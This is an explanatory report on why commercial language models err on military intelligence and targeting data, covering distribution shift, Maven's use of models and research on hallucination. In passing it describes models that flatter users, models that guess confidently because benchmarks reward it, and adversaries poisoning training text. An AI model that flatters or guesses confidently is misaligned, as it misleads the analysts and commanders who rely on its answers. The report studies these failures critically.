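# How commercial language models fail on military data and missions

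## Language models, military data and distribution shift

A commercial model is a language model that a company builds mainly for public and business use, whether it sells access or releases the weights. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Claude was the first leading model to reach classified US military networks, through a partnership that the software company Palantir announced in November 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Military staff now use such models to search and summarise intelligence and to help plan strikes. The models learned mostly from other kinds of material, and a model is least reliable on material unlike its training data.

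### How a commercial model is made

Training begins with pretraining. Engineers gather a very large body of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to lower the average error of those predictions:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token *t* | all tokens before *t*)

Here T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. CSIS lists web text, books and code among the sources of training data. Because the loss is an average, a kind of text that makes up a millionth of the training data has almost no influence on the result. The training data also contain little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff.

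A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Companies therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. They show the model good answers to typical requests, have people or other models rate competing answers, and train it to produce answers like the highly rated ones. Much of this training covers tasks customers pay for, such as writing, programming and office work. At the same stage, companies train the model to follow their safety rules, including rules about weapons and violence.

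The finished model has seen plenty of writing about war, including field manuals, histories, news and veterans' arguments on forums, but few working military documents. Even public facts can be too thinly covered in its training data. Poulson reported in *'Your AI is Your Rifle'* that 2023 course material for US Army special operations staff included white papers written by a language model. One expanded the name of the Pentagon's Project Maven as "Massive Autonomous Visual Analysis Network", which would spell MAVAN. Another credited the Israeli military with Operation Glowing Symphony, an American cyber campaign against Islamic State media. A current model would probably get both right because the facts are on the public web, but more web text does not help with unpublished documents.

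### Distribution shift

Here *x* is an input, such as an intercepted message, and *y* is the correct output, such as its translation or the judgement an expert would draw from it. The training distribution, P(x, y), describes how often each pair of input and output occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution of the data the model is used on. Inputs that are rare in or absent from the training data are called out-of-distribution. Statisticians distinguish three forms of distribution shift.

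*Changed inputs (covariate shift).* The distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but P(y | x), the right answer for a given input, stays the same. For example, a model trained extensively on emails and news stories might be given an infantry company's radio log to summarise, half of it brevity codes and grid references. A trained soldier could do this easily, and the standard for a correct summary hasn't changed, but the model has been trained on few similar inputs.

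In *label shift*, the frequencies of outcomes, P(y), change, but the way each outcome typically looks, P(x | y), stays the same. Suppose fuel trucks and field hospitals move towards a border before 80% of attacks and during 10% of exercises. If one troop movement in a hundred precedes an attack and the rest are exercises, Bayes' rule gives a 7% chance that a movement with trucks and hospitals precedes an attack. If tensions rise until one movement in three precedes an attack, the chance becomes 80%. A model that learned the peacetime frequencies would still answer "exercise".

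In *concept shift*, the meaning of the same input changes, so P(y | x) changes. A building inside a barracks is a military object. If it is walled off and turned into a school, it belongs on a no-strike list, even though its roof and coordinates are the same. US target data did not reflect such a change before the 2026 strike in Minab, Iran, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026).

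Wars tend to change inputs, frequencies and meanings together, but each change has a different remedy. Training on the new format helps with changed inputs, and correcting the base rates helps with changed frequencies. Changed meanings require new information about the world, which no amount of older military text can supply. Not every shift causes an error. Large models can handle many formats that were rare in their training data, especially when the user explains the format in the request.

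### What military data look like

Classified US reports carry a marking on each paragraph, such as (S//NF) for secret and not releasable to foreigners. Messages between headquarters often follow templates in which a value's position gives its meaning. Times appear as date-time groups, such as 051430ZDEC26 for 14:30 UTC on 5 December 2026. In the standard nine-line request for an air strike, the controller reads out the values without their labels. Three consecutive values are a heading, a distance and an elevation, so anyone who loses their place will mistake one number for another.

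Acronyms are also difficult because the same one can have several meanings. ROE usually means return on equity in business text, but it means rules of engagement in an operations order. Even within military usage, AA can mean assembly area or avenue of approach, and IR can mean infrared or information requirement. The surrounding text normally shows which meaning is intended, but terse messages provide little context.

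Signals intelligence, which is drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, resembles web prose even less. An intercept may be half a telephone call in dialect, with nicknames for people and places and gaps where reception failed. It may also contain no language, only the timings of a radar's pulses.

Military data usually gives locations in the Military Grid Reference System (MGRS). In the reference 38S MB 442 847, "38S" is a zone of the globe and "MB" is a square 100 kilometres across. The first half of the digits gives the distance east within the square, and the second half gives the distance north. These six digits identify an area of Baghdad 100 metres wide, and each additional pair of digits makes the area ten times narrower. A wrong digit changes the location, but the reference still looks normal.

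Secrecy rules keep most of this material off the web. The US government has three main levels of classification, confidential, secret and top secret, as DW notes, and it also restricts many unclassified documents. In a list of directives from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017), the instruction on the strategic planning system is unrestricted, the 2015 Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan is secret, and a companion document on contingency planning is not releasable. ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), the services' shared manual on striking targets that emerge during an operation, has restricted distribution, and its appendices are on a secret network, according to its catalogue entry.

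Militaries release their doctrine more often than their records. Anyone can read the joint targeting doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018), and a contents list for their target development standards shows an appendix on the structure of electronic target folders and a sample checklist. Training data can therefore include instructions for a target folder but no completed folders. Old records are released slowly. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reported on an October 2026 Pentagon memo that blamed outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction". Leaks are the main exception, especially the field reports from Iraq and Afghanistan that WikiLeaks published in 2010, but those reports describe wars fought with different equipment against different enemies.

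### Bringing military data to a finished model

Retrieval means searching a document store and giving the model the passages found, so that it can answer from them. In a common design, software splits the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. It converts the user's question in the same way, then gives the model the question and the passages whose lists are closest to it. The question and passages must fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Retrieval supplies facts without changing the model's weights, so the model still relies on its earlier training to interpret an unfamiliar template.

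Fine-tuning on military examples and continued pretraining both change the model's weights. Continued pretraining is further training on raw text from a field, usually before fine-tuning. Both methods require the secret data and a large number of processors in the same secure place. James Mazol, the Pentagon's deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the department cannot train a model on classified data with computing power from commercial data centres, and he has asked Congress to fund government-owned centres (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Retrieval avoids this training, but it also needs a secure computer to run on.

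### From raw intelligence to an approved target

Following joint doctrine, the Congressional Research Service (2025) divides the US intelligence process into six parts: planning and direction, collection, processing and exploitation, analysis and production, dissemination and integration, and evaluation and feedback. Reports from this process feed a separate targeting cycle. The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* lists the steps for building a target list within that cycle, in order: nomination, vetting, validation, listing and prioritization. The table follows an imaginary telephone intercept from the first question to an approved strike.

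| Step | What happens | Where a language model can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | A commander asks where a militia stores its rockets; staff assign collectors to find out. | Drafting and sorting requests |
| Collection | An aircraft records a telephone call. | Hardly at all |
| Processing | Linguists transcribe and translate the call. | Transcription, translation, a first summary |
| Analysis | An analyst compares the call with imagery and older reports, concludes that a warehouse holds rockets, and writes a report. | Searching files, finding patterns, drafting |
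| Dissemination | The report goes to people with permission to read it. | Checking release rules, shortening the text |
| Nomination | Targeting staff propose the warehouse and open a folder on its function, location and importance. | Filling the folder from reports, suggesting candidates |
| Vetting | Intelligence staff check the accuracy of the evidence. | Searching for reports that disagree |
| Validation and listing | Staff check the target against the commander's aims, the law of war and the no-strike list, then rank it. | Summarising legal and civilian-harm material |
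| Weapon matching | A specialist pairs the target with a munition. | Presenting and comparing options |
| Decision | The commander approves the strike and operations staff issue the order. | Drafting the order |

Public sources support several of these entries. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has described language models that take in thousands of detections from image-recognition software, find patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action. CSIS also describes a tool for working with documents that users upload, and a disclosure-policy library that uses a language model. In slides that Poulson found, the contractor Primer Technologies advertised automatic targeting reports built from human, open-source and signals intelligence, but the advertisement isn't evidence that anyone used them.

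Accounts differ on how close the models come to choosing targets. During the 2026 war with Iran, Maven with Claude inside it suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post report relayed by The Decoder. Defense One argues that Claude was only an add-on that gave users a convenient interface to other software, because Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any language model. The two accounts are compatible if the Post report describes Maven as a whole. Defense One's argument is partly inferred from Maven's history, but it fits what is publicly known about Maven's parts.

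A model used as an interface can still introduce errors. If it mistranslates a word in an intercepted call, the mistake appears in the analyst's report as an ordinary statement, and vetting will catch it only if someone checks the recording or finds contradicting evidence. Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, as Defense One notes, but those humans mostly work from text produced in earlier steps.

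### Models in military use in late 2026

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the US military's main software for combining intelligence, choosing targets and directing forces. At US Central Command, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. A user can pick a detected target, compare the available aircraft or weapons, and order the strike on one screen. Harper reported Mazol as saying that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. Logistics, readiness and budgeting staff now use the system too, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026).

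Maven used Claude at first, but moved to other language models during the year after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that by September all Maven work and about 90% of classified work overall had moved off Claude, with the rest due to move by the end of that month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael was in the middle of a lawsuit with Anthropic when he made these comparisons, and they do not measure the models' accuracy.

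The lawsuit remains open. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. The vote was 2–1, and Anthropic petitioned on 13 October for a rehearing. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely.

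On 1 May 2026 (the date given in a letter from Senator Warren's office, 2026), the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other suppliers for its classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The purposes stated in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* are broad, such as combining data and supporting decisions, and an agreement does not show that a company's model is already being used for intelligence work.

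Unclassified work runs on a separate platform, GenAI.mil, which had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). It opened with Gemini in December 2025. On 31 August 2026 it added Grok and ChatGPT Mil, a version of ChatGPT for document-heavy planning, policy, logistics and administration (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

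Outsiders know little about which models the military uses and where. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon would not confirm in November who directs the Maven programme. In September, Michael named ChatGPT and Grok but gave no version numbers, so a published test of a particular release may not describe the model an analyst uses.

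## Four views on commercial models in military work

Few people dispute that military data differ from the text commercial models were trained on, but there is disagreement about how much the difference matters and what to do about it. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, wants to keep commercial models out of intelligence and targeting. Several companies want to retrain models on military material. The Pentagon's leaders want to field each new general-purpose model within weeks of its release. Others, including serving and former officers, worry more about the people who read a model's output than about the model itself.

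### Commercial models are unfit for targeting

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker make the fullest case against military use. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, and Whittaker is president of Signal, the organisation behind the messaging app. Much of their paper concerns personal data, which commercial models absorb in training and an adversary could use to find targets. Two other arguments directly concern errors.

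One of the paper's two arguments is that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, which it gives as the reason companies fine-tune commercial models for the military. The other concerns traceability, which means documenting every component of a system throughout its development. When a conventional fire-control computer fails, an engineer can trace the fault from the requirement to the code to the test that should have caught it. Nobody can do that for a model that learned from billions of web pages and the ratings of anonymous contractors. An adversary could plant false text on the web before a company collects it, or a rater could reward bad answers, and the military would have no record of either.

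Khlaaf and her co-authors want the military to judge AI the way engineers judge other dangerous systems. The developer would state a narrow claim that a test could disprove, then gather evidence for it. For example, the claim might be that a model copies grid references from intercept reports with fewer than one error in 10,000, because "helps analysts find targets" is too vague to test. Some industries have far stricter limits, such as civil aviation, where regulators expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. No public standard sets a maximum error rate for target folders, and human staff have never had to meet one.

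*Mind the Gap* suggests that military systems may need to be separate from commercial models. In comments carried by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf called commercial models a much greater safety and security threat than purpose-built military ones. But Khlaaf and colleagues argue that a military-only model would still be inaccurate, and that attackers could extract its training data through its answers. They leave open how much more accurate such a model might be, and ask policymakers to find out.

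Khlaaf put the case more bluntly in March 2026, days into the war with Iran. *Key Questions on the Role of Technology in the Expanding Middle East* (Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett, 2026) included her statement alongside those of other experts. She wrote that generative models are often only 50% accurate and that hallucination is inherent in their probabilistic design. She also dismissed human approval as a safeguard, because automation bias leads people to accept a machine's output. If Anthropic thinks its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, she argued, they must also be too unreliable to advise a person on targets.

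The 50% figure comes without a named task or model, and accuracy varies too much between tasks for one number to mean much. In *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 correctly answered 92% of multiple-choice questions on public doctrine and defence news. The claim about tasks outside the training data is also too strong if taken literally, since current models solve problems that are not in their training data. The argument needs only the weaker claim that models become less reliable as their inputs become less familiar, and that nobody has measured the size of this drop on real intelligence data.

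In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf added that militaries chain several algorithms together, so that one program's mistakes become the next program's input. Suppose a chain has five steps, each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, any one of which spoils the result. The whole chain is then right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Real chains may do better, because a later step can expose an earlier mistake, or worse, because several steps may share a blind spot.

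The institute's critics could reply that the military should test the models. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes an industry that resists testing before deployment as too burdensome, although other sectors do it routinely. The paper also argues that anyone could see the power of nuclear weapons in a test explosion, while buyers of military AI have had to rely largely on promises.

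### The models need military training data

In Fox Business' *Former Army officer develops offline AI for military use as Pentagon funds*, Tyler Saltsman, the founder of EdgeRunner AI, calls ChatGPT, Grok and Anthropic's models "too generalized". He wants a model that thinks like a military expert and reflects American military culture. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) attributes the problem to companies designing consumer chatbots to keep people asking questions, which tends to make the chatbots flatter users even when the users are wrong. Saltsman considers this flattery a security risk. His company uses curated military data and employs subject experts and former operators as trainers.

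Park and colleagues argue more narrowly that general models remain limited in fields like defence, which require exact knowledge of terminology, doctrine, procedures and recent events. Earlier military models usually went through one kind of extra training on one kind of source. The SALUTE team combined several, using public US doctrine, government documents and ten years of official defence news. Scale AI took a similar approach when it fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 on doctrine, humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. The company announced the result in *Defense Llama* (2024) and said the model also follows the writing style of the US intelligence community. The announcement gives the example of a planner asking how an adversary would attack an American base, but it includes no test results.

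Andrew Markoff, a former Marine special operator who co-founded Smack Technologies, thinks the knowledge needed to plan a large raid has to come from experienced people because doctrine manuals do not contain it. "There is no training set for World War Three," he told reporters, according to Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026). Such a raid needs sensors, aircraft and munitions in the right places within seconds of each other, and Markoff said models like Claude cannot do the necessary calculations of time and space. If he is right, a model trained on public manuals would learn the vocabulary of an operation but not how to plan one.

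Nearly everyone making this case has something to sell or a sponsor that does.

| Holder | Training material | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| EdgeRunner AI | Military documents and websites | Sells models that run offline; has contracts or research agreements with US special operations organisations |
| Park and colleagues | Public doctrine, government documents, defence news | Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence company, supplied 96% of the funding and employs three of the eight authors |
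| Scale AI | Doctrine, humanitarian law, policy | Offers Defense Llama through its own government platform |
| Smack Technologies | Combat data and operators' experience | Raised $32 million to build military models |

Scale AI also had Meta as an investor when it launched Defense Llama (Fortune, 2024). Park and colleagues ask for more caution than the companies do. They release their model for research and do not intend it for real operations.

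The companies often add a second argument, about access. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), all company staff, point out in *EdgeRunner 20B* that an enemy can destroy a data centre or the network leading to it, and that secrecy rules keep much military data off public networks. A small model on a laptop avoids both problems. Sherman Williams, who invests in such startups, told Washington Technology that a model "85% as capable" on a failing battlefield network is better than GPT-5 in a data centre nobody can reach. The access argument would hold even if military training did not improve accuracy. OpenAI, by contrast, presents its cloud-only contract as a safeguard that keeps its models out of weapons.

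FitzGerald and colleagues also report that their model roughly matches GPT-5 in accuracy on military tests that the company keeps hidden. They started from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, so their model inherits its pretraining, including any weaknesses the extra training failed to remove. Pete Walker, a retired Navy commander at the defence firm IntelliGenesis, also criticises large commercial models for telling users what they want to hear. He proposes a framework that makes a model challenge the user's assumptions, which addresses how the model reasons rather than how much it knows about war.

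Secrecy creates another difficulty because the most useful training data are also the most dangerous to include. A model trained on many secret programmes might reveal one of them to a user who is not authorised to see it. Harding, an expert interviewed by Fortune (2026), described a "Catch-22" in which a model either has too much information or cannot do its job. The Decoder reported in March that the Pentagon had nevertheless discussed letting companies train military versions of their models on classified data, after first testing how well models do with unclassified material. By September, the Pentagon still lacked suitable computing power for the classified part, as Mazol acknowledged.

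### Better general models will close most of the gap

Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, signed the AI Acceleration Strategy on 9 January 2026. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), it was the Pentagon's third such strategy in four years. The memo from the Department of War (2026) starts seven projects and demands monthly progress reports:

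- Swarm Forge tries out new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.
- Ender's Foundry builds simulations.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours.
- Project Grant concerns deterrence.
- GenAI.mil gives staff access to commercial models.
- Enterprise Agents automates office work.

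Under the heading "AI Model Parity", Hegseth wrote that frontier models are growing "smarter and more robust every day" and that the department cannot work with models that are months or years old. He told the Pentagon's chief AI office to get vendors' latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. He made a different argument under the heading "Speed Wins", writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A new board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in law, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles.

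The first passage is a claim about capability and the second a claim about urgency. Either could be true without the other.

The capability claim is that general progress will carry over to military work. Hegseth offered no measurements for it, but SALUTE provides some support. GPT-5, a general model, scored higher than the much smaller model that Park and colleagues had trained on defence material. Stronger general models have come out since. A model that reasons better can also make better use of documents it retrieves, or of a message format that someone explains to it. But general progress does not give a model information about a building that changed hands last week, and public benchmarks do not measure how well it reads a garbled intercept. Hegseth did not treat the model as sufficient. He counted two decades of operational data among America's main advantages, and gave officials seven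 days to justify any refusal to share data with the AI office.

The urgency claim compares the costs of waiting and of acting. Let *b* be the monthly benefit of an untested tool over existing methods, before counting its errors, and *h* the monthly harm from all its errors. Then

net gain from fielding the tool *t* months early = *t* × (*b* − *h*)

A longer delay makes the gain or loss larger but does not change its sign. Urgency is therefore a reason for early use only if the untested tool already does more good than harm. Hegseth would add that early use teaches the military things it cannot learn in a laboratory, which raises *b*, and that rivals are fielding AI too. The balance also depends on the task. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* supports speed with examples from contracts, maintenance and supply chains, where an official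 can usually correct a mistake before anyone gets hurt. Those examples do not show that the military should adopt AI as quickly for drawing up target lists.

*The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* (Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2023), from the Netherlands Defence Academy and Tilburg University, makes the best ethical argument for urgency. It argues that the debate focuses on autonomous weapons and the weaknesses of machines, and should also consider the weaknesses of people throughout military decision-making. Planning staff suffer from groupthink and anchor on early information, as when helicopter crews choosing battle positions start from a list they were given. More data and less time make such biases worse. Software can process more of the evidence, test competing explanations and speed up the analysis of an enemy's whole system of targets, which normally takes months.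 The paper calls it "irresponsible and unethical" to ignore that help and so expose soldiers and civilians to more risk.

Their journal accepted the paper in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. It covers many kinds of AI decision support, and text summarisers are one small example. The paper also calls for humans to stay in control, concedes that machine learning has its own biases, and leaves highly complex tasks to people. Its argument shows that any judgement of AI should take human error into account, but not that a 2026 language model makes fewer mistakes than an analyst.

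Critics of the strategy object mainly to what the Pentagon measures. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that the military has adopted language models much faster than anyone can test them for real risks, and that AI companies largely regulate their own safety tests. A writer in Inkstick complains that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption rather than reliability. This is mostly fair, since Hegseth ordered measures of deployment speed, usage and "mission impact", and benchmarks for "model objectivity", but did not ask for an error rate on any military task.

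### People and procedures decide the outcome

Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, published in March 2026, argues that the deeper danger of commercial AI tools is that they worsen human judgement. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander responsible for transformation, told the outlet that people use their brains differently as they rely more on AI, and that officers must remain able to criticise its output. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, worries that models favour tidy step-by-step reasoning and so discourage analysts from following the hunches that uncover rare exceptions. Analysts who stop looking for exceptions are less likely to notice when a model encounters one.

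Commanders want to know how sure their intelligence staff are, but a language model normally gives its answer in the same tone whether the alternatives were very unlikely or almost as likely, which makes the answer harder to check. Planners who compare five routes themselves also learn what to try if the chosen one is blocked, which they may not learn by approving a generated plan.

Wartime pressure adds to the problem. A former senior military official told Defense One that after about two weeks of any conflict a force has worked through its prepared targets and commanders begin demanding new ones. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House fears that human approval could then become a formality, as she said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026). A rough formula shows why this matters:

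errors that reach the commander = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

Here *N* is the number of target folders, *e* is the share with a serious error and *c* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. With 100 folders, a 5% error rate and reviewers who catch 90% of errors, one bad folder gets through in every two batches on average. Now suppose a better model halves the error rate, but staff produce 400 folders per batch and reviewers catch only half the errors. Five bad folders then get through in each batch, ten times as many as before.

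Suppliers and buyers of the models admit gaps in procedure. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists and could not see how the military was using it. Washington Technology reported that Pentagon officials allowed wide use despite their doubts about hallucination and models that fail to follow instructions. A former senior official guessed that the AI companies had one or two people on site to help users, if any. Anthropic was trying to win a dispute with the Pentagon, and the former officials spoke anonymously, so these remarks are better evidence of concern than of how units use the models.

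People who hold this view want trained users, time to check and a clear record of who is responsible for each judgement. They may still think some models are better than others. In *Trust But Verify* (2026), Lt Col Michael Perry of the US Air Force compares models on measures such as truthfulness and robustness, and finds none perfect but some more "mission fit" than others. Perry concludes that models should support human judgement and that trust in them should be based on measured performance.

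### Where the views part

Khlaaf says the errors are inherent. Few would disagree that a system that predicts probable text will sometimes produce false text, but every sensor and analyst also makes errors. Her conclusion requires the stronger claim that the error rate on unfamiliar military data cannot fall far enough for the work. Whether that is true depends on how a model behaves when its input is unlike its training data, and above all on whether it becomes less confident as it becomes less accurate.

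*How high are error rates on military tasks?* An error rate of one in a thousand warrants a different policy from one of one in five, even if both are inherent. The Pentagon's case for speed depends on error rates being low, or at least lower than those of overworked staff. Averages can mislead because a model might answer nearly every doctrine question correctly and still misplace one grid reference in twenty, which is the error rate that matters to people living near the target.

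*Does military training remove them?* EdgeRunner and SALUTE show gains on questions drawn from manuals and similar sources. The case for such training would be much stronger if the gains also appeared on intercepts, wartime reports and deliberate deception, and if the best general model could not match them when given the same documents.

Khlaaf and the officers who worry about procedure agree that people often accept a machine's answer too easily. The officers want better training and more time for review, while Khlaaf treats this weakness as a reason not to use the models for targeting at all. Which of them is right depends on how many errors trained reviewers catch at the pace of a real campaign.

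## Why unfamiliar data produces confident errors

Learning theory gives some support to Khlaaf's claim that errors are inherent in language models, but less than it first seems to. The main theorems show that good results on familiar data do not guarantee good results elsewhere, and that a freshly pretrained model will invent some of its facts, but not how often a finished model will misread an intercepted call. That error rate depends a good deal on whether the model can detect when it is guessing. The best public measurements of this ability come from medicine, finance and general knowledge, not intelligence work.

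### What theory guarantees after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a program that learns to give yes-or-no answers in one domain, the source, and then works in another, the target. Leaving aside a correction for limited samples, they proved that

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

*Source error* is the share of wrong answers on data like the training data.

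Two programs that the training method could have produced may disagree with each other at different rates on source data and on target data. *Divergence* is twice the largest difference between those two rates for any such pair.

*λ* is the error of the best joint predictor, meaning the single program whose error rates in the two domains have the lowest sum.

Suppose a program that flags messages mentioning weapons is wrong about 2% of news stories, half the divergence between news stories and intercepts is 25 percentage points, and λ is 3 points. Its error rate on intercepts is then at most 30%, but it might be 1%. The bound only limits how high the error rate can be, so a high bound does not prove that the program will fail. For large neural networks, the bound is often useless. A network can learn to tell radio logs from news stories almost perfectly, which pushes half the divergence close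 to its maximum of 100 points, and the bound then allows any error rate.

The λ term is more informative. If it is large, no single program does well in both domains, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that training on source data alone cannot be expected to produce a good program for the target domain. Changed meanings make λ large. A program given only the roof and coordinates of the barracks that became a school must be wrong either before or after the change. A program also given a recent report can be right in both periods. This is a theoretical argument for retrieval, but only by analogy, because the theorem covers yes-or-no classifiers and not programs that write text.

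### Why a pretrained model invents facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) deals directly with generated text. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that hallucination can be fixed, but anyone can check the proofs.

They divide all plausible statements into valid ones and errors, then compare writing a statement with judging one. The judge faces a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge by accepting a statement when it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. With V as the number of valid statements, they proved that

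rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − V/E − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/E threshold and the share of the training distribution that does.

The judge can wrongly accept a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates each accepted one with a probability above 1/E, which explains the factor of two. The judge can also reject a valid statement because its probability is too low. A model with a small δ produces low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training distribution. Valid statements make up at most V/E of that output, so the rest are false.

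Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues borrow a method from Alan Turing, who used the share of past observations that occurred exactly once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be something new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some corrections from this figure, and with a billion training examples the sampling correction is about half a percentage point. Military equivalents include callsigns, depot locations and the names of new battalion commanders. Doctrine and message formats repeat across many manuals, so the theorem does not predict high error rates for them.

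The result by Kalai and colleagues assumes that people ask about the same things the training data cover, which limits what it means for intelligence work. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails. It fails, for example, when an analyst asks about a classified fact that never appeared in training. They list this kind of mismatch, called distribution shift, among the causes of error, but they do not prove how large its effect is.

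The theory is also limited by its definition of truth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, defines a fact as anything the source of documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it correctly reported a new rocket store. If an enemy had planted a lie in the source, the lie would count as a fact.

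The most important assumption is that δ is small. Pretraining makes it small because training rescales the model's probabilities whenever that would lower the loss. Later training does not have this effect. The theorem also counts "I don't know" as a valid answer, so a model can avoid all errors by abstaining whenever it is unsure, but its δ will then be large. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a database of questions and answers, with a calculator attached, that replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models with no training beyond pretraining. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), attributes hallucination to training objectives and test incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency".

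For the finished models that the military uses, this is a good answer to the claim that hallucination is unavoidable, but it does not make the models more knowledgeable. An analyst who gets "I don't know" in half the fields of a target folder still has to fill in those fields. A model can also only abstain in the right places if it has some sign of which answers are wrong.

### Why models guess, and how often they abstain

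Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, while the tenth gave partial credit for uncertainty. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they tend to select versions that guess.

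The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* is above *t*. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points.

In the later paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. They told the models how much credit abstaining would earn, at levels equivalent to penalties of zero, one, three and nine points for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With a one-point penalty, all four scored above zero, from 0.14 for Claude to 0.46 for Gemini. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so a model that declined every question would have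 scored higher.

Newer models differ widely in this respect. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from October 2026, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones and doesn't penalize abstaining. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46. The published scores imply that Claude answers 68% of the questions correctly and 22% wrongly, while Gemini answers about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. A military buyer who compared the two on accuracy alone would therefore pick Claude. If each wrong answer deducted nine points instead of one, Gemini would still score about 17 and Claude would score −130, though either might behave differently if told about the penalty.

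OpenAI's figures also show fewer errors in newer models, but they depend on the details of how errors are measured. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI first announced a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% a few hours later. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4%.

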